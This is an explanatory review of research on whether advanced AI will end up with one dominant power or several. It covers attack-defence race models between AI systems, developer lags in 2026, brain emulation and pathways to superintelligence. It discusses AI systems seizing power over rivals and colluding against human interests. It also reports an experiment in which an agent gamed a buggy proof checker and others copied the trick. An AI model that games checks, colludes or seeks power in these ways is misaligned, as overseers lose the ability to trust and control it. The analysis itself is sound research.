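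Research on groups of AI systems could also help people decide how many to build. Critch and Krueger suggest that if the relationships between very powerful systems prove too complex to manage safely, researchers should advise against having more than one, or perhaps against having any.

### Conflict between AI systems

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Jesse Clifton's research agenda from 2019 and 2020 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, focuses on the multipolar case. It assumes that several actors have powerful AI and examines how they can avoid disastrous conflicts.

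The agenda draws on theories of why states go to war when a deal would leave both better off. Suppose two powers dispute something worth 100 units, a war would do 10 units of damage to each, and the stronger one has a 60 percent chance of winning. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 units to the stronger power and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the weaker. Any settlement that gives the stronger power between 50 and 70 units is better for both than fighting.

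But each side may have private information and be too optimistic. If the stronger power thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it will demand at least 70 units. If the weaker one thinks its own chance is 60 percent, it will demand at least 50. These demands add up to at least 120 units when there are only 100 to divide, so no settlement is possible. Bargaining can also fail because neither side trusts the other to keep a promise.

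AI could make such failures rarer or worse. Two AI systems that can inspect each other's code may be able to prove they will keep their promises. They could also make threats they cannot take back. In Bostrom's example, an AI system commits to rejecting any deal that gives it less than 99 percent of the gains. If its rival makes the same commitment, they will never agree.

Alignment alone would not prevent this. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, an April 2020 post that LessWrong lists under multipolar scenarios, Clifton considers AI systems that serve their owners faithfully but have incompatible ideas about bargaining. One developer might train its system to split gains equally, and another to split them according to each side's contribution. Both rules are reasonable, but the systems could end up in conflict. Even competing developers would need to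 coordinate on such rules before deployment.

### Failures that need no dominant system

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, covers a wider range of failures than Clifton's agenda. It sorts them into three kinds by the AI systems' objectives and what people want from the systems.

- Miscoordination: the systems have the same goal but fail to work together, as when two self-driving cars both give way and block a junction.
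- Conflict: the systems have different goals and harm each other or bystanders in pursuing them.
- Collusion: the systems cooperate when people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high without any instruction to do so.

Collusion matters most for polarity because it can turn many systems into one power. Critch and Krueger mention that cooperating AI systems could bargain collectively with states. A government that relied on ten AI systems to check one another would have far less protection if those systems colluded. Superintelligence could also emerge from a large collective of agents, none of which is superintelligent alone.

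*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over economies, governments and cultures without any conflict or collusion. These systems have served people fairly well partly because they depended on human participation. Companies needed workers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests. People may still be able to vote and protest, but this becomes less effective when the state can run without their cooperation. Changes in one area also speed up changes in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby against laws that would slow the replacement.

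No AI system has to seize power for this to happen, and each step may look sensible to the people who take it. A company that refuses to automate loses customers to one that automates, and a country that protects its workers may fall behind its rivals.

Whether people would lose control depends partly on who owns the machines. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s, as cars and tractors replaced them. Bostrom points out that people, unlike horses, own capital and can organise politically. Capital has long received about 30 percent of the world's income. If machines did all the work, its share would approach 100 percent. People could live very well on that income as long as they still owned the machines or could tax them.

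The disagreement is over how long property rights and democratic government would last once the economy and the army no longer needed people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that states funded by AI revenue would come to resemble oil states, whose rulers depend less on their citizens' consent. The AI Impacts project on past losses of property could provide some evidence. A single world government that no longer needed workers or soldiers could also neglect its people, so the danger doesn't depend entirely on rivalry.

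## Is a single dominant AI likely, and would it be safer?

The effort that the unipolar and multipolar agendas each deserve depends on how likely one dominant power is and whether people would be safer with one or with several. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine both questions in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft written for a Center for AI Safety fellowship and posted online for comment.

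The draft defines the "polarity problem" as estimating the probability of a unipolar outcome, given that at least one AI system has general abilities, plans strategically and seeks power. Researchers dispute whether advanced AI would seek power at all, and the draft leaves that question open.

### A race between attack and defence

The simplest version of the model has two AI systems. The leader wants to remove anything that could interfere with its goals, so it attacks the follower as soon as it can. The follower expects this and prepares a defence. Four lengths of time matter:

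- Takeoff time (*T*): how long a new system takes to start acting on its own and become able to carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag (*L*): how long after the leader the follower begins its takeoff.
- Attack time (*A*): how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (*D*): how long the follower then needs to plan and set up a defence.

An attack permanently disables a system that has no defence in place and fails against one that has. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes after *T* + *A* and the defence is ready after *L* + *T* + *D*. The outcome is unipolar if

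*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which simplifies to *A* < *L* + *D*

Takeoff time cancels out because it is the same for both systems. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 10, and the follower is 15 days behind the leader. If takeoff lasts 100 days, the defence is ready on day 125 and the attack comes on day 130. If takeoff lasts 2 days, those dates become day 27 and day 32. The defence is ready five days before the attack in both cases, so the outcome is multipolar. If the leader can cut its attack time to 20 days, it strikes five days before the defence is ready, and the outcome is unipolar.

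This result is surprising because many people expect a fast takeoff to favour a single power. The shape of takeoff also makes no difference in the model, because a finished defence stops any attacker, however capable. Bostrom argued that the shape does matter. If AI needs nine months to get from human level to the point where it mostly improves itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence, a leader with a six-month head start would finish three months before its rival reached the nine-month point. Bostrom thought this would be decisive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that takeoff would matter if the chance of a successful attack depended on the two systems' relative abilities, which seems more realistic.

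Takeoff time also doesn't cancel out if one system needs more of it than the other. In the first example, a follower whose developers spent ten extra days making it safe would have its defence ready on day 135, five days too late.

### From days to probabilities

Nobody knows these times, so the draft gives two ways to handle the uncertainty. The simpler one only requires ranking the three remaining times from longest to shortest. If either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, the leader is certain to win. The draft gives the example of someone who expects the lag to last months, attacks and defences to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack.

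| Longest to shortest | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Unipolar |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Unipolar |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Could be either |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Could be either |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound because the leader can also win in the last two rows, as in the example with a 20-day attack, which takes longer than either the lag or the defence but less time than the two combined. The 0.92 follows from the imagined person's beliefs and is not a forecast. Someone who expected rivals to be only days apart could get a much lower figure.

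The other method gives each of the three times a range. Suppose the times average 30, 15 and 10 days, as before, and vary independently along bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 5 days. The chance of a unipolar outcome is then about 28 percent. Cutting the average attack time to 20 days raises it to about 72 percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that defence will take longer than attack, because research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a system has 100 security flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. If the defender repairs the one it found, there is only a 1 percent chance that it is the flaw the attacker found. But if the defender repairs 95 flaws, the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them rises to 95 percent. Large investments may therefore favour defence, and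 a superintelligence could presumably make very large ones.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The simple model makes eight assumptions. The authors relax the first four in the table formally and discuss the others more briefly.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| Both systems act automatically | A leader attacks only if it expects to gain, so a high cost of failure can deter it |
| The leader can only attack and the follower can only defend | Little, because a follower that attacks risks being struck first |
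| Each system knows whether it is ahead | Uncertainty makes defence more attractive than attack |
| There are only two systems | A unipolar outcome becomes less likely, because the leader must defeat every rival |
| An attack is certain either to succeed or to fail | Relative ability and the shape of takeoff start to matter |
| There is only one round | Later attacks could change the outcome |
| Neither system knows what the other has chosen | The leader must consider how its plans would affect the follower's |
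| The systems cannot bargain | Gains from trade could make a multipolar outcome more likely |

When the leader can choose, it attacks if

*p* × *u*(win) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(fail) > *u*(no attack)

where *p* is its estimate of the chance of winning and *u* is how much it values each result. Say it values winning at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It will then attack if *p* is above 0.6. If failure costs it little and is still worth 50, it will attack at anything above 0.2. Trade between AI systems could raise the cost of failure, since an attacker would lose a useful partner. But a leader that is 92 percent sure of winning would be hard to deter this way. Failure would have to be worth less than −400.

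Extra rivals make more difference. If the leader has an independent 92 percent chance of defeating each of ten rivals, it has only a 43 percent chance of defeating them all. If all ten run the same software with the same flaw, one attack may work on all of them, which would keep the leader's chance of defeating them all close to 92 percent.

Whether rival AI systems can make deals matters for policy. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting what AI systems know about their rivals, because a leader that is unsure of winning is less likely to attack. But in the standard theory of war, which Clifton's agenda applies to AI, uncertainty about an opponent's strength is one of the main reasons bargaining fails. Secrecy could therefore prevent a war between systems that cannot make deals but cause one between systems that can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise this conflict, but they expect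 deals to fail because a leader could accept a concession and attack anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a bargaining model to conflict between AI and people, and argues that poor information and promises that nobody can trust are both especially likely there.

### How far apart developers are in 2026

The lag is the easiest of these times to compare with present data. Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released it a month earlier.

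The gap in cybersecurity is wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

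These figures depend heavily on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored higher in October than leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on a different index from Raschka's, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still beat it. A developer can also deliberately lower a model's score. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working cyberattacks before releasing it.

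Even a perfect benchmark would not measure the lag in the model. That lag starts when an AI system able to seek power on its own begins its takeoff, but a benchmark shows when a product reached a certain score. The measurements also leave out unreleased models. If the leader released its model four months after finishing it, and the follower released its own one month after finishing it, then models released 64 days apart would have been finished 64 + 120 − 30 = 154 days apart.

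The leader also has closer rivals than the best open model. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, and Google's best model had 166. A leader has to defeat every rival, so the shortest lag may matter most. If a defence takes 10 days, the leader has up to 74 days to complete an attack on a rival 64 days behind, but less than 15 if the rival is 5 days behind.

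Rivals with equally good AI systems may still differ in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A Chinese follower might therefore need longer than an American one to prepare a defence, a difference the simple model leaves out.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) also provides some evidence about attack and defence times. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to attack each of six versions of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model broke into all six versions at a cost of about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox sends out updates weekly, so the attacker would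 often win even with no lag. But similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether AI favours attack or defence overall. Stealing a file through a browser is also far easier than permanently disabling a rival superintelligence.

A lag between the leader and its competitors can help defenders if the leader chooses to help them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In the polarity model, those five months would only have given the leader more time to attack.

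*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that several powers are more likely than one, partly because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware can grow only so fast, and the leading developers are close together. The October scores support the last reason. But METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, which is a reason to doubt that the leaders will stay close. Each month, a company moving twice as fast as its rival gains the equivalent of one month of the rival's progress. Current data make it more likely that several powers will exist when advanced AI arrives, but nobody has measured how long a decisive attack would take.

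### Are several AI systems safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think so. Suppose each new AI system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many systems survive, about 10 percent of them will be aligned.

The strength of this argument depends on how many aligned systems people need as allies. As the number of systems grows, the chance that at least one is aligned rises quickly, but the chance that at least 30 percent are aligned falls.

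| Number of systems | Chance that at least one is aligned | Chance that at least 30 percent are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 | 65 percent | 7 percent |
| 100 | Over 99.9 percent | Almost zero |

If one allied AI system is enough to protect humanity, having many systems is much safer than having one. But if protection requires allied systems to control nearly a third of the world's AI, a single system gives people better odds. One view is that a minority could be enough, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. But small states can offer larger ones votes, territory or trade, while people may have little to offer a superintelligence.

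The table also assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. But AI companies use similar training methods and much of the same text from the internet, so one undetected flaw could affect all their models. If either all the systems share a flaw or none do, the chance of at least one ally is 10 percent, whether there are a hundred systems or one. If there is a 50 percent chance that ten systems are linked in this way and a 50 percent chance that they are independent, the chance of at least one ally is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 65, or about 38 percent.

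Developers could reduce this risk by making their systems more varied, which would also make it harder for one attack to defeat them all. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a method that aligns one of these systems might not work on the others. Suppose one shared method has a 50 percent chance of aligning all ten systems, while ten different methods each have an independent 10 percent chance of aligning one. The different methods are more likely to produce at least one aligned system, at 65 percent against 50, but the shared method is far more likely to align most of them.

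Rival systems may also fight, and a war between them could kill people even if many of the systems were aligned. With ten independent systems and a 65 percent chance of an ally, a single system would be safer only if the chance of a ruinous war exceeded about 85 percent. Better alignment methods weaken the case for having several systems. If each system has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, ten systems are almost certain to include an ally, but a single system is safer if the chance of a ruinous war exceeds 10 percent.

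The two dangers also differ in how long they last. A single system is mostly a one-time gamble on whether it is aligned, while the risk of war can continue for as long as there are rivals. If that risk is 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding war is 37 percent over a century and falls below 10 percent after about 230 years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that persistent conflict could make a single system preferable. They think several systems are safer on balance, but do not estimate how likely war would be.

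### The case for one well-governed power

People who favour a single power usually imagine an institution under human control, such as an international agency, rather than an AI system that has defeated its rivals. Such an institution might use many AI systems, so a person can consistently prefer a single government and still want there to be more than one AI system.

Like any singleton, a well-governed power could stop a race that no participant wants, such as one in which companies cut safety tests short. It could also prevent others from getting dangerous technology. Suppose 20 powers can each build a weapon that could destroy civilisation, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of using it. The combined risk is about 18 percent a year. If only one equally careless power has the weapon, the risk is 1 percent.

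The usual reply is that such a government may not stay well run. If people who want to abolish the limits on its power have a 5 percent chance of taking control each decade, they have about a 40 percent chance of doing so within a century. When a dictator takes over one of several states, people can flee abroad and other governments can resist. Neither would be possible under a world government, and its AI could also make a revolt impossible. Supporters can answer that courts, elections and a division of powers would lower the 5 percent, but these safeguards would have to work for as long as the government lasted.

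The safety of a single power also depends on how it forms. If one country tries to use a lead in AI to gain control of the world, its rivals have a reason to speed up their own projects, sabotage the leader's or attack first. The attempt could cause the race and the war that a single power was supposed to prevent. An agreement among several governments avoids much of this danger but takes longer, and the Baruch Plan shows that governments can fail to agree even when only one of them has the technology.

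### What each view means for research

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's practical advice aims to make a multipolar outcome more likely. They tell readers who think a single power is safer to reverse the advice, which works better for some of their proposals than for others.

| Research topic | If several powers are safer | If one power is safer |
|---|---|---|
| AI that finds and repairs security flaws | Gains priority, because it shortens defence time | Still useful, because it also protects people from a misaligned AI |
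| Variety in AI design and training | Gains priority, if alignment can keep up | Loses priority to perfecting one method |
| Bargaining between AI systems | Gains priority | Loses priority once rivals are gone |
| Aligning a single system | Important, because people need allies | Gains the most, because there is no second chance |
| Legal limits on whoever controls the leading AI | Useful within each state | Gains priority, because no outside power can enforce them |

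Limiting AI systems' access to computing power is another example. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, and the lag and defence take 51 and 50 days, or 101 in total. The leader wins by one day. If the limits make attack and defence each take 50 percent longer, the attack takes 150 days, while the lag and defence together take 126, so the follower survives. Someone who wanted a single power might still support the limits, because slower AI development also gives governments more time to prepare.

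Creating more AI projects may shorten the lag between them, but it also makes it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AI, or to find and shut down such systems. The paper therefore doubts that more projects would make people safer overall.

Whichever outcome researchers prefer, they also have to consider how likely each one is. Suppose one project would raise the chance that a unipolar outcome goes well by 1 percentage point, and another would raise the chance that a multipolar outcome goes well by 5. If a unipolar outcome has a 92 percent chance and a multipolar one 8 percent, the first project raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.92 points and the second by only 0.4. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the second project adds 2.5 points and the first 0.5. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*,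 allows for both kinds of work, with decision theory for studying individual AI systems and game theory for studying how several interact.

Researchers could test some of this disagreement before anyone builds a superintelligence by giving models from different companies the same safety tests and checking whether they fail on the same cases. If the failures mostly coincide, adding more companies would provide little protection, and work on varied training methods would deserve more funding. If the failures differ, one company's models could help catch faults in another's.

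## Pathways to human-level AI and beyond it

How different companies build their models largely determines whether those models share flaws. The leading companies now all train large neural networks to predict text, then train them further on tasks such as programming. This is one pathway, or technical route, to human-level AI and beyond.

The pathway can affect when advanced AI arrives and who controls it. If progress requires enormous numbers of chips, only a few companies can afford to take part. If it requires one new idea, a small group could succeed, and the idea could leak. The pathway also affects how well people understand the resulting system and which safety methods work on it. For example, developers can't check a system by reading its reasoning if it doesn't reason in writing.

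### Bostrom's five routes

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described five routes:

- Artificial intelligence: programmers build a system that learns and reasons, and it may then help to improve itself.
- Whole brain emulation: scientists scan a human brain in very fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer.
- Biological enhancement: people become more intelligent, for example because parents select embryos by their genes. Bostrom and Shulman estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points, and the best of a hundred about 19. Each generation would take decades to grow up.
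- Brain–computer interfaces: implants connect brains directly to computers. Bostrom doubted that this would help healthy people much, because surgery is risky and the eyes already deliver information faster than the brain can think about it.
- Networks and organisations: better links between people, computers and institutions make the whole group more capable, as the internet has done for science.

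Bostrom expected the machine route to get furthest, but thought that having several routes made superintelligence more likely. Progress on one route can also help another, since more intelligent people would be better at AI research.

Machine learning is now far ahead of the other four routes. An agenda that divided its effort equally among the five would waste most of it, so the list is more useful for checking assumptions than for allocating effort.

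### Whole brain emulation as a test case

Brain emulation was once a serious rival to AI. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap that divided the work into scanning a brain, translating the scans into a model, and running the model. Researchers would need to understand how the brain's parts behave, but not how the whole brain produces thought. The computing power required depended on the level of detail, from about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second for simple models of neurons to 10<sup>25</sup> for models that include the chemistry inside neurons.

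Supporters hoped that emulation would make advanced AI safer. A copy of a decent person would already have human values, and many copies of a trusted researcher could work on AI safety. Critics replied that scientists would probably learn some of how the brain works long before they could copy a whole one. Companies could use that knowledge to build brain-inspired, or "neuromorphic", AI that was neither human nor designed to be safe. Bostrom also pointed out that a transition to AI would still be needed after emulation, so people would have to survive two dangerous transitions.

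Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, while developing emulation first carries a 5 percent risk but halves the later risk from AI to 10 percent. The total risk with emulation first is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5 percent, which is lower than 20 percent. But suppose that promoting emulation also has a 50 percent chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead, with a 30 percent risk. The average risk is then 0.5 × 14.5 + 0.5 × 30 ≈ 22 percent, which is higher than going straight to AI. With these figures, promoting emulation reduces the risk only if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI first is below about 35 percent.

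Brain emulation research has advanced since 2008 but remains small. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post with the report's executive summary, lists three necessary abilities: recording a brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring and modelling both on a computer. Wiring alone is not enough, since scientists have had a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, for nearly four decades and still can't emulate it faithfully.

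Brain emulation research mainly lacks experimental data, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025). Nobody has yet recorded the whole brain of any organism at the level of single cells. Researchers could emulate animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

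*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong memo written with help from Anthropic's Claude, concludes that human-level AI will almost certainly arrive before whole brain emulation. Even with help from human-level AI, emulation would take at least about another year, because growing neurons, treating tissue and practising on mice all take time. Scanning one human brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes. Scientists would also have to learn the rules by which connections between neurons change over hours and days, and if they got these slightly wrong, the copy might be "effectively drunk or insane".

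The memo's central estimate is that one emulation would need 20,000 advanced AI chips, costing $40,000 an hour. The emulation could think at up to five times human speed, so an hour's worth of human thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

The memo estimates that investing $100 million in emulation research now would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. That would matter only if the world had stopped developing AI, emulations were useful, and the halt would otherwise have collapsed just before emulations were ready. The memo gives the first two conditions a combined chance of 1 percent and the third a chance of 0.3 percent, and assumes that success would reduce existential risk by 10 percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.01 × 0.003 × 0.10, or three in a million.

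Each of these inputs is a guess. If a long international halt became ten times as likely, the answer would be ten times as large. The memo also estimates that the same $100 million would speed up AI by only about a day. The old fear that this research would hasten AI has therefore shrunk along with the old hope, and neither is now a strong reason to promote or oppose the research. The memo finds that the first $10 million would do about five times as much good per dollar as $100 million, which supports a small budget for preparation. That budget would suit work on mapping and modelling insect brains, which would be useful to neuroscience even if nobody ever emulated a person.

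### Four pathways beyond human level

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) starts roughly where Bostrom's first route reaches human level. It describes four pathways from there to superintelligence: scaling, paradigm shifts, collectives of agents, and recursive improvement.

Scaling means using more computing power and data to train and run larger models. Performance has often improved along predictable curves as these inputs grew. The report's estimate of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute suggests there is room for more. The main constraints are the supplies of data, money, chips and electricity, and companies may run out of good new text this decade. They can generate data with simulations or by having AI attempt tasks, but models trained carelessly on their own output can get worse. Researchers therefore need to find out when generated data helps, which abilities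 improve with more computing power, and when further scaling costs more than it earns.

A paradigm shift would replace a basic part of today's method, such as the network's design or the way it learns. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this from gradual additions, such as better long-term memory. Shifts are nearly impossible to forecast. One reason they may be necessary is the "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that AI trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't create fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. They regard AI's mathematical discoveries so far as mostly exploration within concepts that people supplied. Researchers can therefore ask which weaknesses of present systems hint at the next shift, and what they can establish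 in theory about intelligence regardless of a system's design.

A group of AI systems could become superintelligent even if none of its members was. Human-level systems could work together as a company or trade in a market, and an AI manager could talk to every worker at once. The main difficulty is coordination. Errors can spread through a group, and copies of one model may lack the variety that makes human teams effective. Some work also has to be done in order. If a tenth of a project can't be shared out, even a million agents can't finish it more than ten times as fast as one agent could. The report calls for "multi-agent scaling laws" that would describe how performance changes with the number of agents, the task and the kind of organisation. It also raises the question of how people could steer such groups.

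Recursive improvement happens when AI helps to produce better AI, which then helps even more. AI can do this by writing better code and designing better chips, by producing knowledge and data that its successors learn from, or by dividing work among specialists and reinvesting the savings. Suppose AI takes 12 months to double its research ability, then 6, then 3. If the pattern continued, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 24 months, though physical limits would stop it first. If the doublings instead took 12, 18 and 27 months, progress would keep slowing.

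One obstacle to progress is that research gets harder over time. Maintaining the historical growth in the power of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. That would be a modest obstacle for AIs doing research, because tenfold yearly growth in effective compute could multiply their number by 18 in about 15 months.

Evaluation may be a more serious problem. Improving AI requires a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and human judges become too slow or not skilled enough. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues discuss, AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, while some protested and tried to alert the organisers. An improvement process that relied on that checker would have rewarded cheating.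 Research questions include how to test abilities beyond the human level, how quickly returns diminish, and which physical experiments would still limit AI progress once intellectual labour was plentiful.

The four pathways can run in parallel, so this division breaks the rule that parts should not overlap. A company could buy more chips, use them to run a million agents, and have the agents discover a new way of learning that makes the next agents better. All four pathways would have contributed. It is therefore more useful to ask how much each pathway contributes, and what would happen if one were blocked, than to ask which one will happen.

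Overlap between pathways also weakens any policy that covers only one of them. For example, a limit on computing power for training could push companies towards better algorithms or larger groups of agents.

### What drives progress now

Current evidence can be sorted by what makes AI better: more computing power, better methods, or AI's own help. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress, which he said had been the main source of growth in what models can do.

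Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that algorithmic progress is usually measured by how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach the same level of performance. In the DeepMind report's estimate, hardware and investment together contribute a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 a year, so algorithms contribute more than both combined only if their yearly gain is larger than that.

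The estimates fall on both sides of this figure. An older study of the years 2012 to 2023 found a gain of about 3× per year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many different tests on one scale, found about 6×. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16× to 60× for 2023 to 2025. It measured how much less computing power later developers needed to match a level already reached, and included training after the first stage.

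Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They combined model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

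| Source | Yearly gain | More than hardware and investment together? |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9 | No |
| Older study, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | No |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | Yes |
| MIRI, catching up | 16 to 60 | Yes |

The low figure doesn't refute Kaplan. Patel and Han used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations, and many methods help large models much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one design saves 10 percent in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. Patel and Han's experiment also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well.

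Reinforcement learning has made AI models much more capable. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models began improving about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason before they answer.

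Kaplan's evidence comes from a company that sells the models and has kept most of the details secret, but record results from modest training runs are hard to explain without large improvements in method. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article. Companies need it to test ideas and generate data, even if the final training run is fairly small.

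This matters for regulation because laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations to decide which models need the strictest oversight. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for common limits based partly on how well models predict text after pretraining. Such a limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its o3, although o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137.

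Whether recursive improvement has begun is harder to establish. METR attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because the company probably also gave its researchers more computing power. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress = labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power<sup>0.45</sup>

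Doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's later jump may be a delayed gain from the same source, reinforcement learning. The next year or so should help to settle this, because a one-time gain would leave Anthropic's progress at a steady new pace, while recursive improvement should make it keep accelerating unless some friction cancels the effect.

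### Safety research for today's AI or for any AI

Researchers who expect today's methods to lead to advanced AI have good reason to study how to make them safe. Paul Christiano made this case in 2016, calling the approach "prosaic AI alignment". He argued that people might build human-level AI without discovering anything fundamentally new, and that researchers could start testing safety methods on real systems at once. Experiments reveal mistakes that researchers can miss when they rely on theory, and companies can use the results immediately.

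The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2014 agenda, by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, took nearly the opposite approach. They wanted a theory of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, which would apply to any sufficiently capable AI. They compared this to chess, where Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer with unlimited power would play perfectly, decades before any machine could beat the best human players. They argued that practical solutions will rest on weak foundations if nobody can solve the alignment problem even with unlimited computing power.

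There is some historical evidence for each side. In 2017 researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing programs with human judgements of their behaviour, and companies later used the same technique to make chatbots helpful. A method developed for one kind of AI therefore remained useful after a large change in the technology. Theoretical work has been slower to produce usable tools. Genewein and colleagues note that there are theoretical methods for making an AI accept interruption, but nobody has turned them into guarantees for the largest models. In 2024 the institute itself judged that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and made policy and public communication its priorities.

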